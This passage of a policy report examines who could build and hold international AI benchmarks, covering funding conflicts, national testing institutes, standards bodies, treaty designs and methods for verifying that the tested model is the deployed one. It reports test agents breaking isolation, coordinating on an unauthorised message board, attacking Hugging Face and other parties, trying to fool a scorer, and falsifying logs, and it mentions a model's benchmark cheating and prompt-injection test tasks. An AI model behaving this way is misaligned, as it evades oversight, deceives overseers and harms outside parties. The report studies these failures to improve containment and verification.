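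Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised for the secrecy. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but that it had not done so systematically. In its defence, Epoch AI argued that good tests are expensive, that it could publish any model's results, and that it was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

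Epoch AI had not run the o3 test itself, and its lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the score but could not vouch for it. There is no public evidence that he was wrong. The later comparison of held-back problems did not reveal an unfair advantage either, though it could have missed one. But the critics were right to object to the arrangement, because outsiders had to take the word of the company with the most to gain.

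Developer funding does less harm when the developer gets no control over the benchmark. xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation without a confidentiality agreement, and Epoch AI published the 2% result. An international custodian could accept fees for test runs on those terms. It should not let a developer own the tasks or see more of them than its competitors do, and it should tell contributors who is paying before they start. Developers could still help find errors, since they have a strong motive to report those that lower their scores. They have less reason to report errors that raise their scores, so someone else should decide on every correction.

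### When the test itself does harm

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's own test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into systems belonging to other outside parties.

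METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, whereas Hindustan Times reported that they were looking for answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. The agents also expected the scorer to read their records to check how they had succeeded. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

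METR's investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, but METR says the text notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. The account of the motives of the agents under investigation is therefore well informed but not certain.

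If it is right, a broken task can be dangerous as well as unfair, because it gives a capable agent a reason to attack the test. Correcting tasks before a run would reduce this risk but not remove it, since even a sound benchmark has tasks that are too hard for the model. Telling agents how the scorer works might lead them to probe it less, but it would also show them how to cheat, so the custodian has to protect the scorer as carefully as the answers.

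Whoever runs a dangerous-capability test should have a duty to contain it. At a minimum, the tester should check that the tasks are possible, block routes to the internet and between agents, and keep logs that the agents cannot alter. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the agent records it checked, so a log that an agent can alter is poor evidence for a score. The tester should also have people on duty with the authority to stop the run. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an earlier improvised message board, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Under a stricter rule, any sign of escape would end the test, and someone would have to justify restarting it.

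This duty belongs to the laboratory running the test, even when another body owns the tasks. If a custodian sent the flaw-finding benchmark to institutes in ten countries, an agent could escape from any of them and damage a company in an eleventh. The custodian could withhold the tasks until an institute passed a containment inspection, and the institute would have to warn anyone its agents reached. Some institutes would probably fail at first and have to run their tests in another country's laboratory.

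## Existing bodies that could design the benchmarks

Governments that wanted an international benchmark could build on existing bodies. The UN has a panel that assesses evidence on AI, ten governments and regional bodies have institutes that test models together, and standards organisations have committees on AI. Private organisations and universities produce most of the benchmarks these bodies rely on. How much each could contribute depends on its mandate, technical staff and access to models, as well as who makes its decisions, how fast it works and who trusts it.

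### The Panel

The Panel gets its powers from the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which tasks it with issuing scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its yearly report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and the Panel can also issue thematic briefs.

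On an ordinary reading, the Panel's mandate does not include building tests, because a new benchmark and its scores would be new research. The Panel may set up working groups, and someone could argue that a group needed to write tasks to assess a risk properly. That seems a stretch, because the resolution gives working groups no purpose beyond the Panel's own. The Panel could more easily justify comparing existing benchmarks and reporting which ones predict real harm. For example, it might find that models scoring above 60% on the flaw-finding benchmark can usually break into small companies' networks, but it could not tell governments to restrict those models.

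The General Assembly could change this by giving the AI Panel a second role like the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has. The IPCC's assessment reports draw on climate models that other scientists run, but it also has a task force that writes methods for calculating a country's greenhouse gas emissions. Countries use those methods when they report to the UN. The General Assembly could make the change at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, when it may reconsider the Panel's terms.

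The members would need a lot of help with such a job. All 40 serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN Secretariat has to support them from existing resources, though states and companies may donate. The resolution gives them no right of access to any model. It also limits the Panel to the non-military domain, which is awkward for subjects like hacking, where the same skill matters to banks and armies. The Panel could presumably discuss civilian test results but not those of a defence ministry.

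The Panel can work quickly within its mandate, partly because the resolution does not require governments to approve its text, whereas they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The Panel published its brief on the July attack on Hugging Face about two months after the attack.

Trust in the Panel is broad, but the United States does not share it. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and members must keep disclosing their conflicts of interest. But the United States later objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. António Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The US representative also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that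 authoritarian regimes might influence, an objection that a better selection process would not resolve.

### The Network of national institutes

Unlike the Panel, the institutes employ people who build and run tests, and the British and American institutes examine some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

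The Network began in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names that year. The Network's new name emphasises measurement, which members may find easier to agree on than how safe a model has to be.

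The Network is based on a statement of intent that governments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, not on a treaty, so its members have no legal duty to join an exercise, use the agreed methods or accept another member's score. The Network also has no laboratory of its own, so one of the institutes would have to hold any secret tasks for the others, who might worry that it would favor its own country. NIST, which houses the American institute, has announced that the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. The other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, though few say so publicly.

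The members publish what they can all agree on, which so far is guidance on using tests. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) guide expressly leaves out how to build an evaluation, and it also omits safeguard testing. It advises most testers to start by surveying public benchmarks, and notes that two government-backed testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, come with many of them installed. The members' next guidance will focus on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

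### Three institutes, one model

The first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best evidence on whether institutes can reproduce each other's results. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test in which some questions have no answer). Both were easy for models of the time, but the institutes wanted to learn about the testing process. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores.

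| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, 6.5 points below the American one, even though both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. Singapore might have reported that score in good faith if it had been working alone. Instead, the three teams shared their code and logs and read through the model's answers together. They found that the gap came from how the software picked the final answer out of the text and from limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After the corrections, the two scores were 0.2 points apart.

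The reading scores, however, differed because the institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much the choice mattered. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, while the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining detailed instructions for this test. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one. Debugging could not close that gap, because nobody had made a mistake. A rule for models that scored 80 or more would have covered this model based on the American result, but not the British or Singaporean ones.

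The institutes therefore needed weekly meetings and access to each other's code to reach agreement. That is practical for three friendly institutes testing an open-weight model, but it would be much harder if one of them were in a country that the others suspected of spying, or if a developer refused to let the logs leave its premises.

### An exercise on agents

The Network's third exercise, after the multilingual one, tested AI agents. Nine members took part. The United States was not listed among them, although the exercise used its institute's version of a hacking benchmark. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands.

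Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore while completing the task. A third group was ambiguous. For example, an agent might have to send private information to someone who shared a name with another contact, and it could pass by asking which one the user meant.

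The stronger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one about 23%. These figures reflect competence as well as safety. In the ambiguous tasks, an agent that couldn't operate its tools got the same mark as one that leaked a password. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in some failure to carry them out. Scores are also hard to compare across languages, because with 156 tasks a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

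Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, found a case where the score could mislead. The weaker agent scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. But its tools also failed more often in Farsi, and the Canadian team thinks the agent was just worse at following the hidden malicious instructions. If so, the agent would become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improved.

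Human reviewers also disagreed about what was safe. They had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether unblocking a website is always harmful. Some reviewers marked doubtful cases as a pass or a fail, while others left them out. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI judges disagreed with the human verdicts on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, which was too often for them to replace human reviewers.

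In the hacking strand, led by the UK, British, Australian and EU testers ran two other models on 119 exercises, with ten attempts at each. They started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, and removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The models solved few of the harder exercises under any settings, which limits how much encouragement these results offer to anyone who wants comparable scores. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could still hold back a more capable model.

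Faults in the test environment affected 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In the report's statistical analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures (settings that make a model's output more random) and Model F did not. The list of key findings mistakenly reverses the two, so a tester who followed the advice would adjust the wrong model.

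The exercise provides less evidence than the first one about whether institutes would get the same score independently, because Singapore ran the main tests in its strand for everybody and the testers in the hacking strand divided up the variations. This was an efficient way to learn about methods, and each institute contributed skills the others lacked. But a state that refuses to rely on someone else's laboratory would want several institutes to run the whole test separately and compare results.

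### Standards committees and the OECD

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, and each has one vote. Companies take part through their national delegations. SC 42 is therefore one of the few technical bodies where both countries already work on AI, though the American standards body runs its secretariat.

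A new standard starts with a proposal, usually from a national body. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and in a committee the size of SC 42 at least five of them must offer experts. A working group drafts and revises the text until the committee broadly agrees. All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on it. The text passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

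The second condition is often the harder one to meet. If 36 participating members voted 26 to 10, the text would fail despite 72% support, because 28% had opposed it. No single country has a veto, but a bloc of ten could stop a standard in a vote of that size. If the committee makes technical changes after the vote, the members normally vote again before publication. For subjects that are still developing, ISO can instead publish a technical specification, which needs fewer steps.

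The whole process typically takes about three years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adds that ISO and IEC usually revise standards every five years, though a committee can start earlier. Both organizations respond to demand from their members instead of setting their own agendas, and they charge for most of their documents.

SC 42 has so far written mainly about methods. In 2022, it published a specification for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify data, and it has documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. It later began a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119, with parts planned on red teaming and generative AI. None of these supplies a fixed set of dangerous-capability tasks. SC 42 could hardly publish one, because any developer could buy the standard and train on the answers. It could, without needing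 a laboratory, standardise how testers describe their harness, calculate uncertainty and record corrections.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has even wider membership, with 194 states and many companies and universities. Its technical standards are called Recommendations and, like ISO's, are voluntary. The ITU can approve routine ones within a couple of months once a study group considers the text ready. For those with regulatory or policy implications, it must consult member states and then hold a meeting at which no state objects. A benchmark meant for use in regulation would probably take that route, so one government could block it.

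The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, which dates from 2026, could presumably bring ministers and companies together around a proposal, but the proposal would have to go through the ITU's formal approval process to become a Recommendation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites criticism that the ITU's procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies had stopped participating in its work as a result.

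The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that usually decides by consensus, has run a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct since February 2025. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they test for risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not run tests to check the answers. It could make them more useful by asking for the version, harness and margin of error behind each score, which would be a modest change to the questionnaire. However, China is not an OECD member and might not accept the OECD as a neutral collector.

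### Why private benchmarks fill the gap

All of these bodies rely on benchmarks mostly written by others. Almost all the tasks in the Network's strand on fraud and leaks came from seven public sets. Seah and colleagues list 158 source tasks, ten of which Kenya's institute wrote for the exercise. University researchers created the two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode.

Private benchmark makers are quicker because they don't need anyone's consent. A university group can publish a benchmark as soon as it has written the tasks and tried them on a few models, and it gains citations if others use it. ARC Prize can choose on its own to publish scores from two harnesses, and METR can change its rule on cheating. SC 42 would need a proposal, experts from five countries and a vote to do either. Government institutes also write tests, including some of the more dangerous ones, but they often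 keep those secret, so other testers use benchmarks they can download.

Testers then keep using the public sets out of habit. The Network's guide advises testers to consider whether others have already reported scores on a benchmark, which is sensible but favors older benchmarks over newer ones, even when the newer ones are better.

The public sets are not always suited to official use. For the agent exercise, the institutes had to turn questions like "how can I do this?" into instructions like "do this for me", and write new simulated tools. The sets also hid malicious instructions in different ways, which made it harder to compare results on fraud with results on data leaks. An institute that commissioned its own tasks could avoid much of this work.

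Trust in private benchmark makers depends a lot on who pays them and who owns the tasks, as Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI showed. MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, has AI companies as members, so developers help shape a test of their own products. METR and ARC Prize control their methods more closely, but no foreign government has any say in them. These arrangements don't make the scores wrong, but a regulator in Jakarta who adopted one of these benchmarks would have no vote if the maker changed the scoring rule next year.

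### Speed against inclusion

Small groups of experts work faster than bodies open to every state, but they leave most countries out and have less legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* examines this trade-off by comparing three options for who would take part in standards that the institutes would help to write. The first option is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

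| Membership | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global, like SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

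The three could operate side by side, with institutes taking part in each to keep the results consistent. This plan is reasonable, but the example in the first row, in which a small group of like-minded governments agrees on a threshold, is doubtful. Such a group may well agree sooner than a global body would, but a threshold determines how much risk is acceptable, and people in countries outside the group would bear that risk too. Legitimacy therefore matters more for setting a threshold than for choosing a test harness, and the small group, which has the least legitimacy of the three, seems a poor choice to set one. It would be better suited to writing and running the tests.

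Membership also explains less about speed than the table suggests. What a group must agree on, and whether governments have to approve it, probably matters as much as the group's size. The Network has only ten members, yet it took 20 months from its founding to publish its first guidance, which covers only the use of existing automated tests. The Panel has 40 members from many more countries and published a brief on a complicated incident in about two months, but its members didn't have to commit a government to anything.

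The usual argument for inclusion is fairness, but inclusion can also make benchmarks more accurate. When Farsi speakers went through the agent's actions, the institutes learned that a good safety score in Farsi could be a sign of poor tool use. English-speaking experts might have published the score without noticing the problem. Kenya's fraud tasks are a similar case, since people who deal with a kind of fraud every day are more likely to think of realistic examples.

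Wider membership also has drawbacks. Each additional holder of a secret task set makes a leak more likely, and a leaked set about biological weapons could do more harm than the test did good. Members would also spend more time explaining methods to people who haven't run them. These are good reasons to limit who sees the most dangerous tasks, but weaker reasons to limit who chooses the subjects and languages, comments on the method or sees the overall results.

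Most states have no laboratory that could test a frontier model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by people from a Beijing AI safety institute and the University of Cambridge, examined how prepared 24 countries were. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The sample is not representative, and states with less AI policy would probably do worse.

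A state in this position can vote in SC 42 or the ITU, but the vote comes at the end of the process. Experts who attend working groups for years influence the text earlier, and many governments can't spare them. In the Network, Kenya has shown that a smaller institute can write tasks, translate and review the Kiswahili material, and help analyse the hacking results. Nobody outside the Network has a comparable role in its joint exercises. The easiest improvement would be to invite countries that don't yet have an institute to contribute native speakers and local tasks to an exercise, and to let them see the scoring as well as the translations.

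China has strong laboratories but does not belong to the Network. A common benchmark written without Chinese institutes would leave out the makers of many leading open-weight models. The World Internet Conference's report calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence, much as Western institutes do, so the technical aims are compatible. The obstacle is more likely to be a lack of trust over secret tasks and model access. A simple way to test whether trust is the obstacle would be joint work on public tasks, with each side running the same open-weight model.

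### Dividing the work

No existing body could do the whole job, but together they cover most of it. Each could take on work close to what it already does.

| Job | Who could do it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Write the tasks | University groups and private makers, paid by several governments | Developers must not own or preview the tasks |
| Hold the secret tasks and run the tests | A few institutes in the Network | Other states may not trust them |
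| Standardise reports and methods | SC 42 | About three years per standard |
| Judge whether scores predict harm | The Panel | No model access; non-military subjects only |
| Collect companies' own results | OECD | Voluntary and unchecked |
| Train testers in more countries | ITU and the institutes | Money and spare experts |
| Set thresholds | Governments | Disagreement about acceptable risk |

The second row is the weakest because an institute answers to its own government, which may want its developers to do well. Two or three institutes could each hold a copy of the tasks, test the same model independently, and publish their scores together. The first joint exercise suggests that the scores will differ, so the institutes would have to agree beforehand on how to handle that. This would cost more than a single run, but a government that wanted to distort a result would need help from the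 others.

The division also depends on the bodies doing separate work, but some of their work already overlaps. NIST's draft practices for automated benchmarks, the Network's guide and SC 42's series all cover how to test AI. The first two are compatible because the Network built on NIST's draft. NIST is also preparing material for standards bodies through its AI Consortium, an industry group it renamed and expanded in 2026. One of the consortium's task groups will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards to submit to the private-sector process, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

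American methods could therefore reach other countries through the Network and standards committees. Starting from an American draft may save years of work. But the consortium also aims to promote the use of American AI, and a delegation that suspects a commercial motive can vote against the text.

A more direct conflict concerns who coordinates the institutes. The United Kingdom has coordinated the Network since December 2025, while OpenAI's September proposal would give CAISI, the American institute, a coordinating role for the proposal's international standards. The EU's AI Office has two roles that could conflict. It joins the Network's exercises as a tester, but it also enforces the AI Act, for which European standards bodies are writing separate standards. If those standards required a different method from the Network's, the office would have to follow European law.

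The Panel's annual report also assesses some of the same evidence as the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both. Shared leadership should help prevent contradictions, but governments will get two summaries of much the same research.

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, which is broad enough to include testing. If WAICO and the Network each produced a benchmark, a country such as Ethiopia, which is a founding member of WAICO but has no seat in the Network, could get two different scores for the same model and have no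 laboratory to find out why.

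## Designs for a new institution, and how it would check results

If existing bodies divided the work, each government would still have to trust tests run by other governments' laboratories. A new institution could check those laboratories or test the models itself. Researchers have proposed several such institutions since 2023. The designs differ most in whether the institution would examine the companies that build the models or the governments that regulate those companies.

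### Who would test whom

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific agreement about risks, a collaborative would widen access to advanced AI, and a safety project would pool researchers, partly to improve evaluation methods. The fourth, a governance organisation, would set safety standards and perhaps monitor whether states follow them. The UN has since created the Panel, which is close to the proposed commission, but the UN has no equivalent of the governance organisation.

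Ho and colleagues leave open how intrusive the monitoring would be. In the least intrusive version, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter version, the organisation would examine whether each state has good rules and enforces them. In the most intrusive version, inspectors would visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

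*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Each state would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The company or a third party would evaluate each model, and the national regulator would oversee the evaluation. The international body would check that the regulator applies the agreed standards and can enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states advanced chips.

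In one version, a state must apply these trade limits to keep its own certificate. This discourages governments from leaving others to punish rule-breakers, as they usually prefer to do. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch and might unravel if a few large markets left.

The main reason for certifying states is to protect secrets. Inspectors who examine a frontier model closely enough to judge it may also learn how to build one. Even changing a threshold can reveal a secret. Suppose a company finds a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power. Its government knows that the threshold should fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³, but explaining why would reveal to rivals that the method exists. Benchmarks could help, because a regulator who knows how much computing power went into a model and what it scored can estimate the method's efficiency without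 seeing it.

The drawback is that the international body would not normally test models itself. A government that wanted its companies to do well could run a laboratory that kept excellent records but tested leniently. Trager and colleagues would let smaller states hire the body to monitor companies for them, and cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who remarked that a lift certificate is less credible if the building's owner did the inspection. Under their scheme, though, the states with the most advanced companies would inspect those companies themselves. The body could reduce this problem by sending every certified laboratory the same open-weight model and comparing the scores, as the Network did in its first joint exercise.

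*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would eventually examine companies and data centres directly. It would grow in five phases. The national institutes test new models and then build up the Network, and governments agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency then starts to monitor compliance, at first by comparing companies' published promises with what regulators and auditors have found. In the last phase, it tries out visits to data centres. In this design, a testing method becomes a standard once the institutes agree on its steps and each applies them in its own country.

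Belfield would make access to advanced chips the reward for taking part. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to states that meet the agency's safeguards. Companies in a few places, including the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, control the key steps in making these chips, so a small group could run the scheme. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, without China.

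The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly in Beijing, criticises chip export controls and puts the UN at the centre. A platform with a mandate from the General Assembly would set standards and have some authority to oversee them. Countries would jointly develop testing platforms and benchmark datasets for their regulators to use. This is the most explicit plan for shared benchmarks of any design, though it names no custodian for them. Developing countries would be offered more technology and money as an incentive to join, whereas Belfield's plan would deny chips to countries that stayed out.

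*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and sets out a conditional treaty, under which training would continue as normal unless the national institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk.

| Design | Who tests the model | Who checks the tester | Reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organisation | Left open | Ranges from nobody to inspectors | Access to AI, computing or markets |
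| State certification | Company or third party, under a national regulator | The international body | Trade with certified states |
| Phased agency | National institutes | The agency, later with site visits | Advanced chips |
| UN platform | National regulators, with shared tools | The platform, to some extent | Technology, money and reputation |
| Conditional treaty | Institutes or other public bodies | Other states, mainly by tracking chips and data centres | Trade and shared benefits |

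### A year under the conditional treaty

The events below are invented, but they follow the rules that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, with the flaw-finding benchmark as one of the tests.

In January, the institutes set the amount of training compute above which the treaty applies. Proposals for international agreements have put this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the institutes choose 10²⁵. The treaty does not assign anyone to write benchmarks, so three institutes commission the 200 programs for the tests and persuade the others to adopt them. The treaty also has no voting rule, so a single objection could delay adoption for months.

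Suppose a developer rents enough chips for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The cloud company has to report how much computing its customers use, so the authorities learn of the run. Accredited private auditors examine the developer's security and risk management. The institute in the developer's country approves a schedule of tests during training, so testing can start before the model is finished.

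The half-trained model scores 41% in June. In September it scores 62%.

The treaty relies on the institutes' judgement of risk, so the 62% result has no fixed consequence. Two of the treaty's provisions assign the burden of proof differently. One says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. The other requires governments to pause development only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. Because this model's interval runs from 56% to 68%, the institutes could easily remain unconvinced that the risk is acceptable but be unable to show that it isn't.

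The researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues disagree on the same point. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He therefore wants harder tests, with results clear enough to persuade the public that a pause is justified. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. They admit that developers cannot yet provide the ideal evidence, an explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions. The UK institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, so the institutes would find it hard to be "convinced" by test scores alone.

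If the institutes find the risk unacceptable in October, the developer's own government must order the pause. Other members can check whether training has stopped by monitoring the data centre's energy use or asking for an inspection. But the September version remains on the company's servers. Running it takes far less computing than training it did, so outsiders could hardly tell whether the staff were using it.

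In December, the developer presents a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are below a set level, and asks to resume. The institutes also revise the computing threshold. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop from 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10²⁴ after one year to catch equally capable models.

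### Did the institute test the right model?

The September result is useful only if the developer gave the institute the model it is training or plans to release. A developer could hand over a weaker version on purpose, or by mistake if several versions have the same name.

A cryptographic commitment can help with this. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A program called a hash function turns the file of weights into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The developer can publish the code without revealing the weights. The institute calculates the code for the model it tests, and an inspector later calculates it for the copy on the company's servers to check that the two match.

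The first difficulty is that legitimate changes to a model also change its code. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. The rounded model behaves almost identically but has a new code, and so does a model that somebody has retrained to write attack programs. The institute could not tell from the code which change had been made, so the developer would have to register each version, and the institute would have to run at least a short test on it. The code also doesn't cover the filters, tools and instructions around the model.

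A company could also keep the registered model on its server but use a different one to answer customers. To check, an inspector could pick requests from the company's records, rerun them on the registered model on a trusted computer, and compare the answers. If the company had sent 1% of requests to another model, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the same weights can give slightly different answers on different chips, so the inspector would have to tolerate small differences. The company could also leave the requests it sent to another model out of its records.

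### Models that nobody declared

A company could pass all these checks and still have a stronger model that it has not disclosed. The usual way to look for such a model is to look for the computing used to produce it.

A large training run would be difficult to conceal in a small data centre. An advanced chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. A centre with 1,000 of them, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence, would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations and almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. With 30,000 chips, the larger run would take just over three months, but a centre of that size is hard to hide. Newer chips are faster, so these limits would have to change over time.

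Hiding the run in a large, well-known centre would be easier. A company with 300,000 chips for serving customers could use a tenth of them for an undeclared run, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Belfield describes a remote check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a secret run. The auditor learns nothing about the chip's work, which protects trade secrets but makes it hard to distinguish a training run from ordinary customer requests. The auditor would have to compare the results with the company's usage reports.

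Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and devices built into chips. None of them measures what a model can do. Records and remote sensing can reveal where chips are, and built-in devices could reveal more about what the chips are doing. Those devices need further research, however, and may require replacing chips already in use.

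Developers can also make a model much more capable without a large training run. They can retrain it briefly on specialised material, or give it a better harness, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A company could therefore build a dangerous undeclared system from a declared model, and counting chips would not reveal it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. That conclusion covers AI development agreements in general, many of which could limit chips or training runs. It offers less support for a rule based on a benchmark score, because verifying the score also requires access to the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews,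 is more cautious. It finds that researchers have explored many mechanisms but have little clarity about how to combine them without creating new weak points.

### How much the tester needs to see

More access lets a tester answer more questions, but it also exposes more of the company's secrets.

| Access | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, like a customer's | A score on the secret tasks | Refusals or poor prompting may hide a skill |
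| Fine-tuning | Whether brief retraining brings out a hidden skill | The company may have supplied the wrong model |
| Weights | The fingerprint, and signs inside the model that it recognises a test | There may be other models |
| Records of training and internal use | Leads to undeclared models and unreported incidents | The records may be incomplete |

Testers need only an interface to the model to run the flaw-finding benchmark, provided the developer turns the safeguards off. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to leave tests of this kind to private auditors and reserve those that need deeper access for public bodies whose staff have security clearance. They also note that an institute may get deeper access only to models developed in its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results. This would limit the plan for two or three institutes to test the same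 model independently, because the American institute might be the only one with full access to an American model.

The institute does not want to reveal its 200 programs, and the developer does not want to reveal its weights. Both could load their material onto a computer with no outside connection, in a secure room that they guard together. Only the result would leave the room, and they would destroy the drives afterwards. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a similar idea for nuclear weapons from 1996 to 2002. Their equipment measured secret material inside a sealed container and showed the inspectors only a green or red light.

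AI tests are harder to run in a sealed room. A frontier model may need so many chips that the room becomes a small data centre, and both sides have to trust hardware that one of them may have supplied. A score alone would not be enough, because it could hide cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's, so people whom both sides trust would have to read the logs inside the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted data centres among the measures that must be started early.

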